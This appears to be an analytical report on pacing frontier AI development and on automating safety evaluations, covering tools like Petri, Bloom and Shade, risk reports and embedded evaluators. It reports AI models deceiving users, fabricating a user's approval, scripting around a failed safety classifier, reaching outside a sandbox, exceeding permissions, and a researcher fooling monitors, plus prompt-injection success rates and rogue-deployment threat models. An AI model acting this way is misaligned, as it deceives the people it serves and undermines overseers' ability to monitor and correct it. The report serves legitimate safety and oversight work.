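| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
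| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock and the other two from Lifland. The delays grow from left to right, as the derivation suggests, because a company goes through more generations before reaching a later milestone and each takes longer than it otherwise would. The agreement between the two posts is weak evidence that the numbers are right, since both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling.

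Lifland calls his assumptions generous. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Congress is unlikely to pass a law that quickly, and Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A later start or an exemption for small improvements would reduce the delay.

The 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 times its own length and the 14-day wait by 2.6 times, so the longer wait produces less delay per day. To delay superintelligence by a year at the 60-day ratio, developers would need to wait about 174 days with each model, and probably longer if the ratio keeps falling as waits get longer. This may explain why the AI Futures Project suggested nine months.

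Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining has much less effect in these simulations than a waiting period. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the simulation model slightly underestimates this effect. Research continues during the six weeks, and the delay happens only once, while a waiting period applies to successive models.

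Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgements are compatible, since a company that starts pretraining six weeks late may lose a good part of its lead over its rivals even if the date at which AI becomes dangerous hardly changes.

All these figures are highly uncertain. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies the AI Futures Project's model to treat one kind of research judgement separately, the ability to tell whether an improvement in a measured score has any real value. In the original model, AI improves at this as quickly as at the rest of research, but in ronbodkin's baseline it improves at one sixth of that rate because results are harder to check. This change alone delays Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 20 months, from June 2027 to February 2029, which is at least four times as long as any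 delay in the table.

If ronbodkin's baseline is closer to the truth, each new model would probably raise research speed by less, so each wait would delay progress less. But there would be time for more generations, and so more waits, before the milestone. The total delay could be higher or lower than Lifland's estimate.

### Whether the wait is long enough

In his September essay, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposed waiting period would not provide that much time; their figure of 126 days is about a third of a year.

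The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day commitment almost worthless. He assumes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of its models, which he considers optimistic, and that research stops completely during each wait. Six waits would then gain 84 days, which he still finds far too little. His estimate is generous to Anthropic, since the formula gives a gain of only 28 days if each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last.

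Lifland is more favourable. He calls the effect of the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it would be useful practice. A company that has tried a short wait will know how to keep a model away from particular teams, and which kinds of work are hard to classify, before a law requires it to wait for months. He also supports the 60-to-90-day rule but wants a longer wait.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he opposes a pause. Lifland thinks that many years of slower development are necessary, that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, and that an international agreement is therefore probably needed. A 60-day wait is useful if a few months of extra testing would be enough to find and fix most problems, but if the research will take a decade, the wait makes little difference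 unless it leads to a longer one.

Another way to gain time is to limit the share of its computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the takeoff by a year. The share is 64% in their example of a company without a cap. A cap would have an immediate effect because researchers would lose most of their experiments. A waiting period, by contrast, has little effect while successive models are similar and more when each is much better than the last.

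elifland and romeo judge the cap to be about as good as a lag, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. They add that the difference is small enough that whichever is politically easier deserves support.

### Whether anyone can check it

A model's help with research is hard to detect. A researcher could ask the newest model which of ten experiments to run, then run that experiment with the old model. An outsider who looked at the experiment would see nothing wrong.

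In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues more broadly that nobody has settled what "pacing" AI would mean in practice, so supporters can promise benefits it might not bring and opponents can attack things that supporters do not want. Amodei's essay, published 12 days later, partly addresses this by specifying a mechanism and a number of days. It does not define "significantly greater capabilities," and someone would still have to decide which research counts as improving future models.

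That second decision is difficult because the same work can serve several purposes. Research on making a model follow instructions, for example, may make it both safer and more capable. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, an auditor would have to judge the aim of the research. annawang's rule is easier to check, since any internal use other than safety testing is a breach, but it also keeps the new model from safety researchers who want to use it as a tool. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that auditors would need to recognise when people are using AI to automate AI research.

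Dean and Larsen (2026), in the web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips. For each use of a model, the log would show who used which model, when, and whether the model started any AI research jobs. Most of these entries would also include the transcript. An independent auditor would check the log. Dean and Larsen designed this mainly to verify caps on computing power but say that it could also verify waiting periods. If a model finished training on 1 March under a 60-day rule, an entry showing that it worked on a research job on 20 March would reveal a breach.

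They do not consider the basic version secure against a company determined to cheat, because executives could lie, staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge, and the company could run forbidden work on undeclared chips. They think extra measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6% of computing power, even under strong pressure to cheat.

An error of that size may matter more for a waiting period than for a cap. A company that hid 6% of its computing power would exceed a cap only slightly. But that 6% could be enough to ask the newest model about the most important research decisions, which would give the company much of the benefit it was supposed to forgo during the wait. Embedded evaluators, who can talk to staff and see how they work, might notice use that isn't in the logs.

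### Who bears the cost

If only one company waits, its research slows while its rivals' continues at full speed. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait would set a company back about two weeks by the time AI research was fully automated, and a 60-to-90-day wait about two months. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the longer wait could use up most of a lead. Competitors have little reason to wait voluntarily. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

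This may explain why Anthropic adopted 14 days itself but asked for 60 to 90 in law. Häggström rejects that reasoning, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, without waiting for competitors to do the same. Amodei could reply that a company that falls behind loses its influence over how others behave. He argues in his essay that responsible practices spread partly because companies copy their rivals, especially the one in front, but admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field.

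A law would remove the disadvantage among American companies but not between the United States and China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the American advantage comes mainly from having about nine times as much computing power for AI, and much less from being a few months ahead in research. As AI does more of the research, that computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. If so, the United States could slow down for a while and still catch up quickly. Parrack also considers how the advantage could weaken, for example if export controls on chips fail or China decides to pool its computing power.

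Lifland and colleagues add that slower American development would also slow China's, because Chinese developers can train their models on the output of American ones and could steal American algorithms or weights. Weaker American models would leave them less to copy. This argument works best for a uniform lag. If the wait applied only inside the company, Chinese developers could still learn from the newest American model as soon as it went on sale, while its own developer was waiting to use it.

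## Which parts automated research could shorten

Faster tests can save time wherever a model's release or internal use depends on when the tests finish, but they cannot shorten a fixed waiting period. AI already does part of the testing.

AI helps most with the evaluation steps that involve writing or reading large amounts of text or code. The table lists the steps of an evaluation in order. An environment is the simulated computer system, company or customer that the model interacts with in a test.

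| Step | What AI can do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Designing tests | Write hundreds of scenarios from a short description | Choose which dangers to look for |
| Building environments | Write code, play the user, invent the replies of tools | Check for loopholes and unrealistic details |
| Elicitation | Search for prompts and attacks that work | Decide when to stop searching |
| Running | Find and fix crashes | Supply chips and wait |
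| Grading | Score open-ended behaviour | Check a sample, grade specialist work |
| Reading transcripts | Read everything and flag the worst cases | Read a small share closely |
| Reaching a judgement | Review a draft report | Make the decision and answer for it |

Debugging is a promising place to save time because it takes up much of the week or two that METR needs to measure a time horizon. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes staff using the model extensively, through the programming tool Claude Code, to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems.

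AI is less reliable at checking an environment for loopholes. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that about half of its training environments for computer use rewarded cheating or made it possible. Some showed a login screen but supplied no password, so the model learned to guess one. Anthropic had checked the environments with older models that were too weak to find some of the cheats. It has since found that weaker models catch more of them when given much more computing time and better instructions. Similar loopholes in a test environment would distort its scores.

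AI may improve the results of elicitation more than it shortens the work. On one automated test of AI research ability, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental scaffold as with Anthropic's standard one. AI agents could try many more scaffolds in a week than people can, but testers may still use the whole week because there is always another scaffold to try.

Tests run faster mainly when they have more chips, and some delays are deliberate. For example, Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark by running each of 89 tasks 15 times. It spread the 1,335 runs over three batches at different times so that temporary conditions would not skew the score.

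Automation has changed the reading of transcripts more than any other part of testing. For the alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts. Its experts read hundreds of them, or roughly one in a hundred, and models reviewed many of the others. The whole assessment still took what Anthropic calls "many person-days of expert time".

### Petri

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for alignment audits, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then holds a long conversation with the model under test, playing the user and simulating any tool responses. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic says this lets researchers test an idea about a model's behaviour with "only minutes of hands-on effort".

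The first trial of Petri covered 14 models and found deception and unprompted whistleblowing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which two auditor models each worked through 181 seed instructions, producing 362 transcripts for every model tested. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored each transcript, for a total of 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. xAI's Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. It tended to do things nobody had asked for and misdescribe them when questioned.

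Version 2.0 also added a classifier that checks each message from the auditor and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. This made the temptations subtler, and some models failed to notice them, so a lower rate of misbehaviour did not always mean a better-behaved model. Anthropic's staff discovered this by reading transcripts themselves.

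People also still write the scenarios. Anthropic says most of the time goes into listing behaviours and situations worth testing. Its staff then try rough versions on a few models, read the results and revise. Anthropic's own larger audit also uses handwritten scenarios. For Claude Mythos Preview, it ran 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 of them and scored roughly 30 kinds of behaviour, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method. Writing that many scenarios takes a long time, but staff can do it before a new model exists and reuse them for the next one.

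The latest version, Petri 3.0, is meant to make the tests more realistic. An add-on called Dish runs the audit inside a real programming tool, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, using that tool's own instructions and functions instead of invented ones. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that no AI company controls Petri.

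### Bloom

Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months later, measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages:

1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, with any examples, and explains in detail what to look for.
2. It writes scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
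3. It acts out the scenarios with the model under test, many at a time, playing both the user and the tools.
4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

The researcher's main job is to read sample scenarios before the large run and adjust the settings until the test measures what they intended.

Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to build tests of four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, and ran them on 16 models. They needed only a few days to conceive, refine and generate the tests. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, which produced 19,200 transcripts. At ten minutes each, one person would need 3,200 hours, or 80 working weeks, to read them all.

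To check the judge, the researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 means that two judges rank the transcripts in the same order. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. A high correlation doesn't show that the scores match. A judge who marked everything two points too low would still rank the transcripts perfectly, but could miss behaviours, because Bloom counts a behaviour as present only at a score of 7 or more. However, Opus 4.1 and the researchers agreed most often on transcripts with very low or very high scores. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which may have helped those models do well.

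In another check, Gupta and colleagues gave models secret instructions to behave in ten peculiar ways, and Bloom distinguished them from ordinary versions in nine cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as much, so there was no difference to find. Nine successes out of nine is encouraging, but at 95% confidence it is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 28%. Bloom was also told which behaviour to look for each time, which an auditor examining a new model doesn't know.

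The choice of testing model can change the results a lot. For one peculiarity, a tendency to become more and more cheerful during a conversation, the scores of the altered and ordinary models differed by about one point when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios and by about six when other models did. A developer that relied on a single automated tester could therefore miss a fault that another would have found in the same time.

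Gupta and colleagues do not recommend Bloom for checking whether a difficult mathematical answer is right or a program works, because the judge may not be able to tell. Bloom also cannot reveal behaviour that depends on real consequences, because the tools in its scenarios are imaginary.

### Automated red-teaming

Software can also attack a model's safeguards. Shade, a system from the security company Gray Swan, looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file that trick an agent into doing something harmful. Shade combines automated search and reinforcement learning with ideas from human attackers. Gray Swan trains it against older Claude models on a set of scenarios, then runs it unchanged against the newest models.

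For Anthropic's September system card, Shade made 200 attack attempts in each of 40 programming scenarios, or 8,000 in all. Against Fable 5.1, 9.3% succeeded without special protection and 2.1% succeeded with probes, a safeguard that inspects what the agent reads. The automated records also helped locate the weakness. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier had sent 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

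Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. Its success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 91%, compared with 2.7% for the earlier attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Opus 5 had not changed, so the first result mostly reflected a weak attacker. Anthropic considers the new test much harsher than real conditions because Shade trains on the same scenarios it will attack. Even so, a developer that finished its red-teaming in a day with the weaker attacker would have badly underestimated what a better one could do.

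Human attackers still come up with new ideas. Another Gray Swan test replays 1,804 attacks that people invented in public competitions. Replaying them against a new model is quick, but the competitions have to be held first, and Gray Swan keeps holding new ones because models and attack methods change.

### What stays slow

Trials with people are hard to compress. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which teams of experts had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the work teams produced with Claude Opus 5.5. The newer model made participants more productive, but each trial still took 16 hours, and organisers still had to find experts to take part and others to grade the reports.

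A developer can avoid this delay by skipping the trial. Anthropic says it may do so for models that do not advance the frontier, when the result is unlikely to change its assessment. Skipping the trial saves more time than any automation, but it depends on knowing in advance that the model is not much more dangerous than the previous one.

Some faults appear only during long use. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. In one case, the model needed the user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In another, a safety classifier had stopped working, and the model wrote and saved a script to get round future failures. Testers could imitate such a failure, but they thought of doing so only after a real one had occurred.

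By the rule of three, an observer needs about 30,000 responses to be 95% sure of seeing a fault that occurs in one response in 10,000. A monitoring model can read that many quickly, but the responses have to come from real work, so they accumulate only as fast as staff use the model. Anthropic accepts that some behaviour is too rare for any feasible number of automated investigations to describe well.

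The final decision also stays with people. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, and a separate team critiqued it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, and the chief executive then decided which level of safeguards the model required. AI can help write such a report in an hour, but the two people responsible for the decision still need time to understand the report.

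Clear thresholds would make these decisions faster. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers plenty of data and then decides on a general impression, and he wants to know what score in the biology trial would have changed the decision. But fixed thresholds can stop being useful as models improve. Anthropic had set scores below which it could easily rule out dangerous ability in AI research, and Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. The company then relied on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with existing or near-future tools, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools.

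### From 20 days to 10.1

An invented example shows how much these slow parts limit the savings. Suppose an evaluation takes 20 working days and AI makes set-up and analysis ten times as fast:

| Part of the work | Days now | Days with faster set-up and analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 5 | 0.5 |
| Running | 4 | 4 |
| Analysis | 6 | 0.6 |
| Expert testing and approval | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 10.1 |

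Making set-up and analysis ten times as fast makes the whole evaluation only about twice as fast, even though they are more than half of the work. The other nine days would remain even if set-up and analysis took no time.

Expert testing and approval now take up half of the total, so further savings have to come mainly from these steps or from the runs. Using more chips to cut running time from four days to one would shorten the original evaluation from 10.1 days to 7.1. Doing four days of expert testing while the automated tests are still running would shorten it to 6.1 days instead. This would require a model version that is ready for the experts earlier, but it would not require better AI.

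The savings are larger when a test fails. If engineers have to fix the model and testers have to repeat the whole evaluation, two rounds take 20.2 days instead of 40.

A tenfold speed-up is an assumption and may be optimistic for some of this work. If set-up and analysis became only 1.8 times as fast, the speed-up in METR's pilot with Fable 5, the evaluation would still take about 15 days.

### More models to test

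Faster research can produce better tests sooner. Tests go out of date when models become too capable for them or, as Anthropic notes, when the questions leak into training data. Researchers can then use a tool like Bloom to generate new scenarios from the same description.

But faster research also produces more models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026 and published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. METR published its summary on Mythos 5.2 seven weeks after that. The average gap was five weeks, or 25 working days. At that pace, a team that needed 20 days for each model would be busy 80% of the time. Cutting the evaluation to 10.1 days would reduce that to about 40%, but if the number of models doubled, it would rise back to 81%.

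New abilities add to the work as well, because each may need its own tests. The change in a testing team's workload is roughly:

growth in number of models × growth in testing per model ÷ speed-up in testing

Petri's library of seed instructions grew by 63%, from 111 in its first version to 181 by January 2026. If all testing grew by that much and became 1.98 times as fast, as in the invented example, testing about a fifth more models would use up all the time saved. The problem is probably smaller than this for automated audits, because running 70 more scenarios takes little time once someone has written them, but it is larger if a new ability requires another trial with human experts.

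Much therefore depends on whether AI can design good tests of new abilities by itself. For now, it can produce variations on tests that people think of much faster than it can think of the right tests itself. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Claude Mythos 5 choose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Those are serious weaknesses in a test designer, and as of METR's November update, newer models had still not designed a useful test. METR also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

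The number of measurements can also grow faster than anyone's understanding of them. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how much the model's suspicion that it was being tested had shaped its behaviour. The score was 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic would have to run further experiments to find out.

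### Models that help to test themselves

Anthropic staff used Opus 4.6 to debug its own tests while under time pressure. The model's system card acknowledges that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the systems that measure it. It also warns that as models improve and schedules stay short, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6. It thinks its usual training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and it found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence may have come through systems that Opus 4.6 had helped repair.

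Honest mistakes can do similar damage. If a model wrote a grading script that counted crashed runs as good behaviour, the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall even if behaviour had not improved, and the error would affect every run. People make such mistakes too. Gray Swan found that some earlier Shade results for Claude models were labelled "without thinking" although the models had reasoned before answering. The mislabelled results had already appeared in published system cards.

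A model acting as judge might also favour transcripts from related models. Anthropic tests for this by telling the judge that Claude wrote a transcript and checking whether the score goes up. *Section 4b*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the effect was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but larger for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 was slightly more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show this. A bias of 0.2 points changes few verdicts, and testers can remove the label, but it is harder to remove a blind spot that two models share because they learned from similar data.

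Using judges from several companies, as Petri 2.0 did, makes a shared blind spot less likely. Testers can also plant known faults, as Gupta and colleagues did with the ten peculiar models, and see whether the automated system finds them. They can also have people check a random sample of the transcripts the judge rated harmless, since reading only the flagged ones would not reveal what it missed. These checks use up some of the time that automation saves. Two extra days of human review would raise the total in the invented example from 10.1 to 12.1 days, still almost eight days less than before.

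Anthropic has tried having one Claude model review the company's assessment of another. It asked Mythos 5 to read a nearly finished draft of the alignment section for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and say whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5 had access to many of the company's internal messages, including most of the discussion about the assessment, and could direct other agents to help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also contains a review by Claude.

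Mythos 5's review found the draft accurate and candid, but noted that it omitted two incidents staff had discussed alongside one it described, as well as gaps in the audit that staff knew about. Anthropic broadly agreed, but replied that it could not describe the two incidents without permission from outside partners and that it considered them less concerning. The review was more than a formality, because it found real gaps and disclosed them to readers. But Mythos 5 is closely related to the models in question, and Anthropic wrote its instructions. The review also compared the draft with what staff already knew, so it could not reveal problems that nobody at the company had noticed.

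Outside testers found a problem that Anthropic's own evaluations had missed. One of Anthropic's partners was testing Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials the model ran code that fetched files from outside the sandbox. Anthropic rates the incident as minor because the model did not hide what it was doing and changed nothing outside the test. It acknowledges that its automated audit has little coverage of very long tasks and of many agents working together. When the partner searched its earlier results, it found that Fable 5 had done the same.

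## Spreading assessment over the whole cycle

A developer can spread its testing over the whole cycle instead of doing it all in one window before release. It can test checkpoints during training, give outside evaluators continuing access, report on its risks at fixed intervals and keep monitoring a model after release. A January 2025 article listed in METR's *Updates* made the case for this, arguing that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that pre-deployment testing alone is therefore inadequate for managing the risk.

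| Approach | Work it takes off the critical path | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on checkpoints | Set-up, debugging, early repairs | Changes late in post-training |
| Scheduled risk reports | Review of the company's monitoring and general methods | Models that appear between reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Arranging access, learning the company's systems | Whatever the company withholds, or a small team has no time to check |
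| Monitoring after release | The search for rare faults | Harm that nobody can undo |

### Checkpoints during training

Testers who have already evaluated an early checkpoint can run a short comparison when the final version arrives, and repeat the whole evaluation only if the two versions differ too much. If the comparison takes c days, the full evaluation takes T days and the chance of having to repeat it is q, the expected testing time after training is:

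expected days = c + q × T

With a three-day comparison, a 15-day evaluation and a one-in-five chance of a repeat, this comes to six days. Testing early saves time on average if the chance of a repeat is below 80%. The formula holds only if the comparison detects every change that matters, and a three-day check of known dangers may miss some.

Early tests also help only if someone examines the results. In January 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and did not discover the incident until August, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

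By then, its staff had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases and disclosed three. They found the fourth only because they came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed while they were assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If Anthropic had run such a scan on the test's transcripts in January, it would probably have known about the incident before the launch.

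### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, assessed four companies instead of a single model. It covers February and March, when METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. The main danger METR studied was a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

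METR assessed the agents' capabilities using six benchmarks, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

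To judge whether agents would attempt harm, METR relied mostly on real incidents and on agents' cheating in its own tasks. It put little weight on benchmarks designed to measure a tendency to misbehave. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish the task or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

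METR also tested whether the companies would catch a misbehaving agent. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes written while planning the attacks. Models at the time had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, where a monitor could read it, so METR thought they would find the same attacks very hard. In October, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research published the results of another three-week exercise, at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses. Both exercises were too long to fit into a typical pre-release window.

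METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months", so its findings about what agents could not do were reliable for only a short time.

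No release had to wait for this work, and later tests could build on it. When METR evaluated Mythos 5 in June, it relied largely on the Frontier Risk Report for information about earlier models, and could concentrate on how far the new model went beyond them. METR still wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

### How old the evidence gets

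Evidence in a scheduled report keeps ageing until the next one replaces it. If reports appear every T months, and each comes out d months after the date it covers, the latest published evidence is between d and d + T months old. Its average age is:

average age = d + T/2

Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, so T is about six months. The August report covered the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August, so d is about one month. On this schedule, the latest published evidence is four months old on average and seven months old at worst. At the recent rate of progress, Anthropic's best model gains nearly 10 points on the company's capability index in four months, about twice the average gap between its internal and public models.

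The February report, which covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, was out of date even sooner. By 8 May, when METR published its review of the report's section on automated research, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for ten weeks. METR pointed out that neither the report nor the review applied to that model. METR (2026) also judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it left out the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

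Scheduled reports cover things that a release test would miss. The August report assessed "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release. It also disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had a coverage gap from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the document. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary, highlights a different disclosure, that unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring. Both faults lay in how Anthropic ran its models, so testers could have spent months examining the models themselves without finding either.

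### METR's October review

In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's best guess was that "low" was right, but for different reasons.

Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if it had. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect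 a higher risk. A "low" rating is weak evidence if the methods would have produced it even when the risk was higher.

An argument that a model is safe because it could not carry out serious sabotage also has to be made again for each stronger model, since a successor might be able to. Evidence that a training method reliably produces well-behaved models would carry over better to successors. METR published its review on 20 October, 14 weeks after the report's coverage date, and by then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

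Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the models or the monitors themselves. Even so, the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more information when it reviewed the report's section on automated research, because Anthropic had also shared extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early-warning threshold. Such a warning would have been more useful to Anthropic in July, while it was preparing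 the next models, than in November.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators could shorten that delay because they can examine a model while the company is still building it. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators who already have logins and know the company's systems can start testing a new model on the day it first runs.

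Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, whose work includes red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, will lead the firm's part. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. This lets them check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, which no test of a finished model can establish. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

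Other companies have promised less. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Amodei describes the accord as advocating steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, but a company could partner with an auditor without giving it anything like an employee's access.

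Continuing access also creates a security risk, because attackers could reach the company's secrets through an evaluator's systems. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its infrastructure. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

### Whether insiders can stay independent

In September, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke.

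METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic replies that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Neither condition covers friendships, but METR meets the financial one fairly well. It takes no payment for its assessments, although it accepts free access to models, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states. In August it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments. Accenture's independence raises different questions, since it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and nobody has settled how to fund such work.

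Bringing in more organisations partly addresses the complaint about staffing. Anthropic is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor has legal authority, while METR works inside Anthropic with the company's permission. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, but it made no redactions, and METR published its criticism with its conclusions unchanged. That is some evidence of independence, although the review did not put a release at risk.

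METR had obtained the right to disclose Anthropic's heavy redactions to its November assessment of research speed, and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but must still trust METR's interpretation of what is missing.

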